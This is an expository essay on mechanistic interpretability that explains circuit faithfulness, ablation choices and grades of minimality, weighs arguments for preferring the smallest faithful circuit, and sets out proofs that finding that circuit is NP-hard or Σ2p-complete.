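# Choosing the smallest faithful circuit: minimality as a criterion in mechanistic interpretability, and why it is hard to compute

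## Circuits, faithfulness and the different meanings of "smallest"

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to describe, in terms a person can follow, the steps by which a trained neural network turns an input into an output. They often explain a single behaviour by proposing that a particular part of the network, called a circuit, produces it. To test the proposal, they switch off the rest of the network and check whether the behaviour remains. Many different circuits in one network can pass this check, and a common suggestion is to prefer the smallest. However, "smallest" has at least four meanings in the literature, some much weaker than others. All of them depend on how researchers divide the network into parts, how they switch parts off, and how closely the circuit's behaviour must match the full network's.

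### Graphs, circuits and size

A computational graph represents a network as components joined by the connections that carry values between them. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the components are usually attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each position. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) explain that researchers choose the graph's level of detail before they look for any circuit. The same model can be a graph of heads and MLPs or a graph of single neurons, and each component can have a separate copy for every position in the text. Researchers also have some choice about which connections to draw. Every component of a transformer adds its output to a running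 sum that all later components read, so many researchers connect a head in an early layer directly to one many layers later.

A circuit is a subset of the components or connections of such a graph. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a subgraph whose parts jointly contribute to a particular computation or behaviour. Its size is the number of components or connections it contains, depending on the study. Conmy and colleagues count connections. For the task of completing a range of years with a later year, their algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) counts neurons.

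Much of the research on circuits in language models uses one test case, indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, observed that a short rule solves the task: collect the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Their circuit has 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. That is 18 percent of the heads but only 1.1 percent of the pairs of a head and a text position, so the circuit's relative size depends on which unit is counted.

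### Switching off the rest

Ablation removes a component from a running network by replacing its value with one that should carry no information about the task. A replacement is necessary because later components still need an input. Three kinds of replacement are common.

Zero ablation, the simplest option, replaces a component's output with zero. Wang and colleagues give the standard objection that zero is arbitrary and later components may rely on the average output of an earlier one as a constant. They found the results noisy. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of inputs, and the choice of set determines what information is removed. For IOI, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This keeps the information that a name belongs in a given place but removes the information about which name occurs twice.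 Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input, usually a prompt altered so that the right answer changes. Conmy and colleagues prefer it because more interpretability projects had used it. They also report a 2022 argument by Chan and colleagues that zeros and averages take the network too far from the states it can actually reach. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists further variants, including optimal ablation, which uses whatever constant reduces the model's performance least.

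A stricter standard is that an irrelevant component should be replaceable by any value it takes on ordinary training text, not only by its average. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges that mean ablation is the weaker test for this reason, and reports that the stricter condition was much harder to satisfy in early trials.

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) shows how much the choice of replacement matters in a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. Oskin identified the components behind individual predictions, kept only those, and replaced everything else. The model still produced the same word in 33 percent of cases with zeros, 5 percent with averages and 3 percent with values from another input. When Oskin instead replaced the identified components and left the rest alone, the three methods agreed to within seven percentage points. The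 methods differ in the first test because much of what this model computes at a given position pushes against the word it finally predicts. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes that opposition, so the circuit looks better than it is.

The replacement value is also only one of several settings in an ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six, including whether to ablate components or connections and whether to do so at every text position or only some. It compared seven earlier papers on these settings and found that no two used the same combination. A claim that a circuit reproduces a behaviour is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the ablation used to test it.

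### Faithfulness as a test with a tolerance

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the full network's behaviour, within a stated tolerance, when everything outside it is ablated. Researchers start from a number that measures the behaviour. For IOI it is the difference between the scores (logits) that the model gives to the right name and to the wrong one. Wang and colleagues write F(M) for the average of this difference in the full model and F(C) for its average in the circuit, and they judge faithfulness by the gap |F(M) − F(C)|. In GPT-2 small F(M) is 3.56, and their published circuit leaves a gap of 0.46, so it recovers 87 percent. Another common measure puts the result on a fixed scale. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) it has the form

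(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the measure of the behaviour, averaged over the data, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A circuit that does no better than total ablation scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Conmy and colleagues compare whole output distributions instead, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide and grows as they move apart.

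All of these are matters of degree, but to identify *the smallest faithful circuit*, we need a condition that each circuit either meets or fails. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) sets such conditions, for instance that a circuit's output never differs from the network's by more than a tolerance δ. Loosening the tolerance can make the smallest passing circuit smaller but never larger, because every circuit that passes at a strict tolerance also passes at a looser one. The form of the condition matters too. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) requires a score of at least 0.95, which a median of 12 neurons reaches on prompts in the style of children's stories. But scores there can exceed 1, when the neurons outside the circuit would on balance have suppressed the right answer. A minimum score accepts such a circuit however far it overshoots, whereas a limit on the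 absolute difference would reject it if it overshot by too much.

A definition of faithfulness must also specify the inputs on which the circuit and the network have to agree. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit locally faithful if it matches the network on a given, finite set of inputs, and globally faithful if it matches on every possible input. Nearly all experiments on language models test local faithfulness. Hadad and colleagues tested whether local agreement extends to similar inputs in four small image-processing networks. They searched for circuits that matched the network on small batches of images, then checked each circuit on all slightly altered versions of those images using a verifier, a program that can prove statements about a whole region of inputs at once. The share of circuits that stayed within the tolerance on all the altered images was 19 percent for handwritten digits,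 28 percent for traffic signs, 47 percent for the CIFAR-10 photographs, and below 10 percent for a fourth task. When the researchers built the stricter requirement into the search, the digit circuits grew from an average of 12.6 neurons to 15.8, out of 31. The size of a circuit therefore depends on the range of inputs used to test it, as well as on the network it came from.

The whole network always counts as a faithful circuit, whichever ablation, tolerance and range of inputs one picks. It has nothing outside it to ablate, so its output matches the network's exactly. Adolfi and colleagues call it a trivial solution, and Miller and colleagues make the same remark. It is useless as an explanation because it is the very object that needs explaining. Faithfulness can rule circuits out, but a great many may remain. Choosing among them requires another criterion, and the usual candidate is size.

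### Four grades of minimality

A toy network by Hadad and colleagues shows why "as small as possible" is ambiguous even when everything else is settled. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and six components:

- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2
- v6 = x2 XOR x2, which is always 0

The output is the XOR of all six. XOR gives 1 when an odd number of its arguments are 1, and 0 otherwise, so two equal values cancel. Here v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and v6 contributes nothing, so the output is x2. An ablated component counts as 0. A circuit counts as faithful only if it outputs x2 on all four possible inputs, which is the strictest possible test.

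The six components have 64 subsets. Since v6 is always 0, including it makes no difference, so we can consider the other five first. The output must not depend on x1. If a subset contains both or neither of v2 and v3, and both or neither of v4 and v5, then x1 cancels out and v1 must be present to supply x2. This gives four faithful circuits: {v1}, {v1, v2, v3}, {v1, v4, v5} and {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5}. If a subset contains exactly one of v2 and v3 and exactly one of v4 and v5, those two combine to x1 XOR (x1 XOR x2) = x2, so v1 must be absent. This gives four more: {v2, v4}, {v2, v5}, {v3, v4} and {v3, v5}. Any other combination either leaves x1 in the output or loses x2. Each of the eight faithful circuits can include or omit v6, so 16 of the 64 subsets are faithful.

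Hadad and colleagues distinguish four increasingly strict grades of minimality. For each grade, the table shows how many circuits in the toy network meet it, with an example that meets no stricter grade.

| Grade | Condition, besides being faithful | Circuits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks faithfulness | 16 | all six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks faithfulness | 8 | {v1, v2, v3} |
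| Subset-minimal | Removing any non-empty set of components breaks faithfulness | 5 | {v2, v4} |
| Minimum | No faithful circuit anywhere in the network is smaller | 1 | {v1} |

Quasi-minimality, which Adolfi and colleagues introduced, is a very weak condition. The full set of six components satisfies it: v6 can go without any effect, but taking out v1 leaves an output of 0. In this network the condition excludes no faithful circuit at all, because every one of the 16 contains some component whose loss changes the output. (Hadad and colleagues illustrate this grade with the first five components. That circuit is quasi-minimal, but it is also locally minimal, since removing any one of the five breaks it, so the full six make the cleaner example.)

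Local minimality rules out circuits with idle parts like v6, which leaves the eight circuits without it. It does not rule out circuits with parts that can be removed only together. In {v1, v2, v3}, removing either v2 or v3 alone leaves the other with nothing to cancel it, and the output becomes x1 XOR x2. Removing both leaves {v1}, which is faithful. A researcher who tested the components one at a time would conclude that all three were essential, even though v2 and v3 only cancel each other.

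A locally minimal circuit can be arbitrarily larger than necessary, and not only for XOR. Hadad and colleagues also describe a network that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and returns it unchanged. One unit passes x along, and beside it are any number of paired units, with one unit in each pair adding x and the other subtracting it. Removing any single unit makes the output wrong, so the entire network is locally minimal however many pairs it has, even though the first unit alone would be enough.

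Subset-minimality closes this gap by also considering the removal of several components at once. Five circuits in the XOR network are subset-minimal: {v1} and the four pairs. Removing either or both components of {v2, v4} breaks faithfulness, yet this circuit is twice the size of {v1}. The two circuits share no components, so removing components from the pair can never produce {v1}. Only the last grade, the minimum circuit (some papers write "cardinally minimal"), compares a circuit with all others in the network rather than with its own parts.

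In the example, {v1} is faithful, {v1, v2} is not, and {v1, v2, v3} is faithful again. Adding a component to a faithful circuit can therefore break it, and adding another can repair it. This is why local minimality and subset-minimality differ here. They would coincide if the faithfulness test were monotone, meaning that a circuit that passes the test still passes when it gains components. The same behaviour occurs in trained networks. Oskin kept progressively larger portions of the graph behind a prediction and found that the share of predictions preserved rose and then fell, even though each larger set contained all the smaller ones.

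The counts in the table also depend on using the global test. If we required agreement only on the input x1 = x2 = 1, the network and v2 alone would both output 1, so {v2} would be faithful and as small as {v1}, even though it computes x1 rather than x2. If we required agreement only on x1 = x2 = 0, where the network outputs 0, the empty circuit would pass.

### What papers mean by "minimal"

Authors use the word "minimal" for all four grades, often without saying which they mean. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit "minimal" if it contains no smaller faithful circuit, which is subset-minimality, and reserve "minimum" for the smallest faithful circuit in the network. Barez and colleagues describe a line of research as the search for "minimal sets" of components but don't specify the grade. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats minimality as a measurement, the fraction of the network's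 connections that a circuit contains, rather than as a condition.

Wang and colleagues use "minimal" in another sense, probably the one most likely to mislead. They require that for every component of a circuit there is some set of other components such that, once that set is gone, removing the component makes a large difference. They illustrate this with a network of two identical, parallel chains of components, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour. Both chains together satisfy the criterion, because each component becomes essential once the other chain is missing. Yet with both chains in place, one can remove any single component, or an entire chain, without losing the behaviour. A circuit that is minimal in this sense can therefore fail even the weakest of the four grades.

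## The case for preferring the smallest faithful circuit

Researchers prefer the smallest faithful circuit mostly because small circuits are easier to compare, test and read. They also draw on statistics and the philosophy of science to argue that when two explanations fit the evidence equally well, the simpler one is more likely to be correct. Finding that a network relies on more components than its smallest faithful circuit contains would count against this second argument, because the circuit would be an incomplete description of the network. The circuit may still be the easiest one to test.

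### An objective rule for choosing

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two teams that studied small networks trained on the same mathematical task and proposed contradictory mechanisms, though both explanations seemed valid. Without a rule for choosing between such explanations, researchers can only suspend judgement or follow their own preferences. Size leaves less room for preference, because once the graph, the ablation and the tolerance are fixed, anyone who counts a circuit's connections gets the same number. Some authors now include size in the definition of circuit discovery. For example, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) describes it as a search for a minimal subgraph that keeps performance within a margin ε.

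A common scale also lets researchers compare search methods. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark for this purpose, with four tasks and language models ranging from GPT-2 small to one with eight billion parameters. Many search methods give each component an importance score and keep those above a threshold, so any single circuit depends on the threshold as well as on the method. To remove that dependence, the benchmark takes circuits from each method at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the network's connections to all of them. If f(C_k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a proportion k of the connections, on the scale where total ablation scores 0 and the full network scores 1, the two scores are

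CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk.

CPR is high when a method's circuits perform the task well at many sizes. CMD is close to zero when the circuits behave much like the full network, and it penalises performance above the full network's as well as below it. A method does better on both scores if it reaches high faithfulness with few connections. A competition held the same year adopted the benchmark and described the goal as identifying a minimal set of components (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025).

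These scores rank methods but don't identify a smallest faithful circuit. They use no tolerance, and they average over a range of circuit sizes in which circuits with under a tenth of the connections make up only a tenth. Mueller and colleagues also trained one model to contain a known circuit for IOI and scored methods on how well they found its true connections. In ordinary networks nobody knows the true connections, so researchers have to judge circuits by their faithfulness and size instead.

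Counting is also a crude measure of simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that it is often unclear what counts as one entity, and that a count gives very complex and very simple entities the same weight. Many circuit studies, for example, count a whole MLP layer as one component, the same as a single attention head.

### Circuits that researchers can test

The second argument is that researchers make more testable claims when they propose a circuit without spare parts. If they propose a subset-minimal circuit, they predict that removing any component or combination of components will break it, so a single ablation that leaves the behaviour intact refutes the proposal. If they allow idle parts, they make no such prediction about those parts.

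Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a more general version of this idea, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch. A good explanation should be hard to vary, meaning that nobody can alter it slightly without making it worse. They define an explanation E as hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability that E assigns to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity. Removing an idle component from a circuit lowers k and leaves Acc unchanged, so a circuit with idle components cannot be at a maximum. The complete record of a network's computation also fails, because changing one weight slightly will usually make little difference to performance.

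This argument supports only subset-minimality. In the XOR network from the previous section, {v1} and {v2, v4} are both subset-minimal, and the argument gives no reason to prefer the smaller one. The predictions also apply only to the circuit on its own. In Wang and colleagues' example of two parallel chains, removing a part of one chain breaks the circuit made of that chain, but the full network still works through the other chain.

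Running all these tests is practical only for small circuits. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) notes that a circuit of 13 connections has 2^13 = 8,192 subsets and 78 pairs, so a researcher can test every one, but a circuit of 400 connections has 2^400 subsets, which is more than 10^120. Even the 26 attention heads of the published IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets, and Wang and colleagues tested only a sample of them when checking whether the circuit was complete. Senthil Kumar trained models further to shrink their circuits, then tested every subset of 19 small ones. Eleven had no smaller faithful subset, and the other eight contained connections that could be removed.

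These tests establish that a circuit contains no smaller faithful circuit, but a smaller one might exist elsewhere in the network. Senthil Kumar's graph of GPT-2 small has 2,041 connections, and there are roughly 10^31 ways to choose 12 of them. So although exhaustive checking shows that small circuits are easier to examine once found, it cannot show that a 13-connection circuit is the smallest in the network.

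### Circuits that people can read

Many researchers also expect smaller circuits to be easier for people to understand. Hadad and colleagues cite seven papers for this view, but call it a convention and offer no experiment to support it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect it to philosophical work that treats understanding as a form of compression. They add that a very complex account of a network would have little point, since the network is already a complete causal model of its own behaviour.

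The claim that smaller circuits are easier to understand is plausible, but it has been tested surprisingly little for an assumption so many papers share. *Causal Razors* (Lam, 2023) cites psychological experiments in which people judged the simplicity of a causal explanation by the number of causes it invoked. Counting a circuit's components fits that intuition. But those experiments concern only judgements of simplicity, not whether people can use a simpler explanation, for example to predict what a model will do on a new prompt.

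### Parsimony as evidence of truth

Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and argue that simplicity makes an explanation more likely to be true, other things being equal. They draw on four accounts of scientific explanation to identify properties with this effect, which they call explanatory virtues. They rank simplicity among the three most important, with being hard to vary and fruitfulness, which is success in predicting new observations. However, they distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of entities, the length of the explanation in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. They regard the number of entities as the weak measure, and they rate existing circuit methods as only middling on simplicity.

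The usual argument for measuring length in bits runs as follows. Suppose that before seeing any data we give an explanation of length |E| bits a probability proportional to 2^(−|E|), so that each extra bit halves it. By Bayes' rule, the most probable explanation after seeing the data x is the one that minimises

|E| − log₂ P(x | E).

The second term is the number of bits needed to record the data given the explanation. The most probable explanation therefore gives the shortest total description. This derivation is sound, but it starts by assuming a preference for short explanations. It also depends on the language they are written in, since a different language assigns different lengths.

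The length of a circuit's description depends only partly on the number of connections. Specifying which 13 of a network's 2,041 connections belong to the circuit takes about 110 bits, and specifying 400 takes about 1,450, but specifying all 2,041 takes almost none because there is only one way to include everything. The whole network is a long explanation only because the description must also cover what its parts compute, which a count of connections leaves out.

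Causal discovery, the branch of statistics that infers causes from correlations, has developed the case for parsimony in more detail. Each hypothesis is a graph with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. According to the causal Markov condition, each variable is independent of everything it does not affect, once we know the values of its direct causes. A graph is compatible with the data if the data show every independence that the graph implies. Forster, Raskutti and colleagues observe in *The Frugal Inference of Causal Relations* (2018) that a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independencies and is therefore compatible with any data. Similarly, the whole network always counts as a faithful circuit.

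Several conditions have been proposed for choosing among causal graphs compatible with the data. Zhang, in *A comparison of three Occam’s razors for Markovian causal models* (2013), discusses two forms of minimality. One, due to Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, rules out a graph if it would stay compatible with the data after losing some of its arrows, which corresponds to subset-minimality. Pearl's stricter condition rules out a graph if another compatible graph implies all the same independencies and more. Forster and colleagues propose a still stricter condition, frugality, which allows only the compatible graphs with the fewest arrows and corresponds to the minimum circuit. They defend it by arguing that graphs with fewer arrows are generally more informative, because they imply more independencies and so rule out more possible data.

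Frugality leads to the truth only under an assumption. *Greedy Relaxations of the Sparsest Permutation Algorithm* (2022) cites a proof by Raskutti and Uhler that a search for the sparsest graph succeeds if the true graph is among the sparsest compatible ones and any others equally sparse imply the same independencies. A standard example, which Forster and colleagues use for a related purpose, shows how this assumption can fail. Contraceptive pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but they also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which also causes thrombosis. If the two effects cancel exactly, pill use and thrombosis are uncorrelated. The true graph has three arrows, but a graph with only two, in which pregnancy is an effect of both the pill and thrombosis, also fits the data, so frugality selects the false graph. The XOR network contains similar cancellations, and its smallest circuit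 omits four components that are active but cancel in pairs.

Measures of simplicity can also disagree about which graph is simplest. Lam proves that a graph with fewer arrows can need more parameters, the numbers that specify how strongly causes affect their effects. For example, if four two-valued variables cause a fifth, the graph has four arrows and needs 20 parameters, 16 of them for the fifth variable, one for each combination of its causes' values. If instead one variable causes the other four and one of those four also affects another, the graph has five arrows but needs only 11 parameters.

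The argument is also harder to apply to circuits. In causal discovery, researchers don't know which arrows exist, and a missing arrow implies that one variable has no direct influence on another. In a neural network, they can read every connection from the weights, so omitting one from a circuit can only imply that it does not matter for the behaviour. But the smallest circuit may omit connections that do matter.

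In *Ockham's Razors* (2015), the philosopher Elliott Sober argues that simplicity is evidence only in particular circumstances, and he describes two. In the first, the simpler hypothesis makes the observations more probable. For example, if two students hand in identical essays, a shared source explains the match far better than independent work does. In the second, the aim is to predict new data, and a model with fewer adjustable parameters is less likely to have fitted noise. Where neither applies, simplicity may make a theory convenient, but it is not a reason to believe the theory.

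Neither argument seems to apply directly to circuits. Two circuits that reproduce a behaviour equally well make it equally probable, so the behaviour alone doesn't favour the smaller one. Overfitting is usually a worry about larger models, but here it is a worry about smaller circuits, because the largest circuit is the whole network, which matches itself on every new input. In experiments by Hadad and colleagues, the small circuits often failed on slightly altered images. Arguing that the smaller circuit is more likely to be the real mechanism requires evidence about the mechanisms that training tends to produce.

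### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for a way to measure understanding without counting components. They reasoned that someone who understands a network should be able to prove, without trying every input, that it performs well, and that better understanding should allow a shorter proof. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLPs, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends most to large numbers and copies what it attends to.

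The researchers then wrote 102 proof strategies. Each is a program that uses the weights to calculate a lower bound on the model's accuracy, and the proof's length is the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. Mean ablation sets unexplained parts to a typical value, but a proof has to allow for the worst values they could take. The table shows four of the strategies. "Unexplained dimensions" are the free parameters still needed to describe the model's behaviour, given the proof's assumptions.

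| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^30 |
| Treat the model's three pathways separately | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Also use the pattern of attention to avoid checking many cases | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Also approximate the attention scores cheaply | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2^12 |

Shorter proofs generally relied on more understanding but gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was tighter for models that fitted the proposed description more closely. A short proof is therefore not good evidence on its own, since even an empty proof guarantees an accuracy of at least zero. Gross and colleagues also found that small errors in different parts of the network could, in the worst case, add up enough to make the guarantee worthless. All four proofs in the table concern entire networks,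 so the results support explanations that compress the computation but provide little evidence on whether a circuit with fewer components is more accurate.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the method to the dispute that Ayonrinde and Jaburi use as their example. The networks have one hidden layer and learn to combine permutations of five objects, of which there are 120. Wu and colleagues turned one of the two published explanations into a proof, which gave no accuracy guarantee for any of 100 trained networks. A proof based on their own explanation, which combines elements of both, guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to run every input. It gave no guarantee for roughly half, and inspection showed that many of those networks did not work as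 the explanation described. Ablation-style experiments had been less discriminating, giving similar results on a network for which the older explanation could not be right. However, a failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the fault may lie in how researchers translated the explanation into a proof.

Nobody has yet extended the method to whole language models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a way to derive proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes a network's activity in many layers with one shared set of features. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, this approach gave informative bounds for single MLP layers, but the errors were too large to guarantee anything about the full model.

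The networks that Wu and colleagues study can build circuits from different mathematical representations of the permutations. Two of these representations have the same dimension, but a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for one and 100 for the other, and networks learn the 25-neuron version much more often. Across the representations, the smaller the structure one requires, the more often networks learn it. Training therefore seems to favour small circuits in this setting. But each trained network contains several such circuits and roughly adds their outputs, so an account of only the smallest would omit the rest.

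## The objection that the smallest circuit cannot be found efficiently

Advice to prefer the smallest faithful circuit is useful only if somebody can find that circuit. Networks have far too many subsets of components to test one by one, but a large number of candidates doesn't by itself make a problem hard. Adolfi and colleagues give the example of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects a group of points. The number of possible trees grows exponentially with the number of points, yet simple algorithms use the problem's structure to find the shortest one quickly. For multilayer perceptrons, Adolfi and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can find the smallest circuit in every network, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

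### Efficient algorithms and reductions

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most proportional to n^c, where n is the size of the problem and c is a fixed number. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer. NP contains the yes-or-no questions whose yes answers have a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes longer.

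Finding the smallest faithful circuit is at least as hard as deciding whether a network has a faithful circuit with at most u neurons, because knowing the smallest circuit answers that question for every u. If the circuit only has to match the network on one given input, the decision problem is in NP, because one can check a proposed circuit by running it on that input and comparing its output with the network's.

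Computer scientists use reductions to show that a problem is hard. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for B would give a fast algorithm for A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would therefore prove that P equals NP.

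Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* noted in December 2026 that the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the question as unsolved. In November Anthropic published a proof of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, which one of its models wrote and the proof-checking program Lean verified. However, NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the paper's statement that the result does not resolve P versus NP. OpenAI and Anthropic also announced faster algorithms for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about satisfying a list of logical conditions. According to Eurasia Review, these would refute the stronger conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness therefore rules out polynomial-time algorithms, but it does not show that a problem takes exponential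 time.

### A network built from a graph

The proof starts from a problem called CLIQUE. A graph is a set of points, or vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. A clique is a set of vertices in which an edge joins every pair. CLIQUE is the problem of deciding whether a given graph contains a clique of k vertices, and it is NP-complete. Adolfi and colleagues show how to turn any graph and any k into a network whose smallest circuits correspond to cliques.

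Each neuron in the network adds up its inputs and a constant called its bias, then outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The last neuron is different: it outputs 1 if its total is above 0, and otherwise 0. (One definition in the paper also gives 1 when the total is exactly 0, but the construction needs the stricter rule, which the proofs use.) A circuit consists of some of the neurons and all the connections among them. It must include the input and output neurons, and the missing neurons contribute 0, so this is zero ablation. The network has four layers, and all its connections have weight 1:

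- one input neuron, which receives the value 1
- one vertex neuron for each vertex, with bias 0, which copies the input neuron
- one edge neuron for each edge, with bias −1, which reads the vertex neurons at the two ends of the edge
- one output neuron, with bias −(k(k − 1)/2 − 1), which reads all the edge neurons

An edge neuron outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 if both its vertex neurons are in the circuit, and 0 if either is missing. We set the output neuron's bias so that it outputs 1 only if at least k(k − 1)/2 edge neurons are active, which is the number of pairs among k vertices. A graph with fewer edges than this cannot contain a clique of k vertices, so we can exclude those graphs. For all others, the full network outputs 1.

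The question is then whether some circuit with at most k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons also outputs 1. If the graph has a clique of k vertices, one such circuit consists of the k vertex neurons, the k(k − 1)/2 edge neurons between them, and the input and output neurons.

Conversely, any circuit that outputs 1 must contain at least k(k − 1)/2 active edge neurons, along with the vertex neurons at both ends of each edge. Fewer than k vertices don't have that many pairs, so the circuit needs at least k vertex neurons. Together with the edge, input and output neurons, these reach the size limit. The circuit must therefore contain exactly k vertices with an edge between every pair, which is a clique.

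Building the network from the graph takes polynomial time, so an algorithm that found the smallest circuit in every network in polynomial time would also solve CLIQUE, and therefore every problem in NP, in polynomial time.

### A ten-neuron example

As an example, we use a graph with four vertices, a, b, c and d. Edges join a, b and c in a triangle, and another edge joins c to d. We look for a clique of three vertices, so k = 3. The network has ten neurons: four vertex neurons, four edge neurons (ab, ac, bc and cd), one input neuron and one output neuron. The output neuron's bias is −2, so it needs at least three active edge neurons to output 1. In the full network all four are active, the total is 4 − 2 = 2, and the output is 1.

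The size limit is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. The circuit for the triangle has exactly eight neurons, and its total is 3 − 2 = 1, so it is faithful. Every circuit keeps the input and output neurons, which leaves 2^8 = 256 ways to choose among the other eight. Only seven of these are faithful:

| Vertex neurons kept | Edge neurons kept | Number of circuits | Neurons in each | Subset-minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
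| a, b, c | ab, ac, bc | 1 | 8 | Yes, and the minimum |
| a, b, c, d | cd and two of the triangle's edges | 3 | 9 | Yes |
| a, b, c, d | ab, ac, bc | 1 | 9 | No, d is idle |
| a, b, c | ab, ac, bc, cd | 1 | 9 | No, cd is idle |
| a, b, c, d | ab, ac, bc, cd | 1 | 10 | No |

Suppose a researcher starts with the whole network and tries removing one neuron at a time, keeping each removal that leaves the output at 1. If the first neuron removed is d or cd, the search ends at the triangle. If it is ab, ac or bc, the search ends at a circuit of nine neurons from which no more can be removed. Hadad and colleagues prove that repeated passes of this kind always end in a locally minimal circuit, but which one depends on the order of removal.

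The gap can be much larger than one neuron. Suppose k = 10 and the graph contains a ten-vertex clique and 45 other edges, no two of which share a vertex. The clique's circuit has 45 + 10 + 2 = 57 neurons. The 45 other edges also produce a subset-minimal circuit, but each edge needs its own two vertices, so that circuit has 45 + 90 + 2 = 137 neurons.

All the weights are positive, so adding neurons to a circuit can never lower its output. The faithfulness test is therefore monotone, and the cancellation that caused trouble in the XOR network can't occur. The problem is still hard because edges with vertices in common require fewer neurons when included together, and an algorithm has to find the set of edges that shares the most vertices.

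### Agreement on every input

So far the circuit has had to match the network on a single input. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the same construction also covers global faithfulness, where the circuit must match the network on every input. The network has one input neuron, so the only other possible input is 0, and the network and all its circuits output 0 on that input. Finding the smallest globally faithful circuit is therefore also NP-hard.

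In general, the global problem appears to be harder still. We can check whether a circuit matches the network on one input by running both on it. But a network that reads 784 black-and-white pixels has 2^784 possible inputs, about 10^236, and no short proof is known in general that a circuit matches the network on all of them. The global problem is to decide whether there is a circuit such that, for all inputs, its output agrees with the network's. Problems of this form make up the class Σ2p. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) describes these as the problems that would be in NP if we could get the answer to any other NP question instantly. Computer scientists strongly believe that Σ2p is larger than NP.

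Adolfi and colleagues prove that the global problem is Σ2p-complete, meaning that it is in this class and is as hard as anything in it. They use a reduction from minimum DNF tautology, a problem about logical formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF). Such a formula is a list of terms, and it is true if at least one term is true. For example, "x, or not x, or both x and y" is a tautology because it is true whatever x and y are, and it remains one without its third term. The problem is to decide whether some k terms of a given tautology form a tautology on their own. In the version used for the proof, each term combines three variables or their negations.

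For a formula with v variables and T terms, the corresponding network has 3v + 2T + 2 neurons:

- v neurons read the variables, and 2v more represent each variable and its negation.
- Each term has a pair of neurons, and a term can affect the output only if both are present.
- One extra neuron has to be active for any term to count. It is active on every input only if the circuit keeps all the neurons for the variables and their negations.
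- One neuron produces the output.

Because of the extra neuron, a globally faithful circuit can be made smaller only by dropping terms. If the smallest sufficient set has k terms, the smallest globally faithful circuit has 3v + 2k + 2 neurons, so finding that circuit also finds the smallest sufficient set.

Since the local problem is in NP, researchers can efficiently translate it into a satisfiability problem and use existing solvers, which often do well on large instances even though satisfiability is NP-complete. The global problem has no such efficient translation unless NP and Σ2p are equal.

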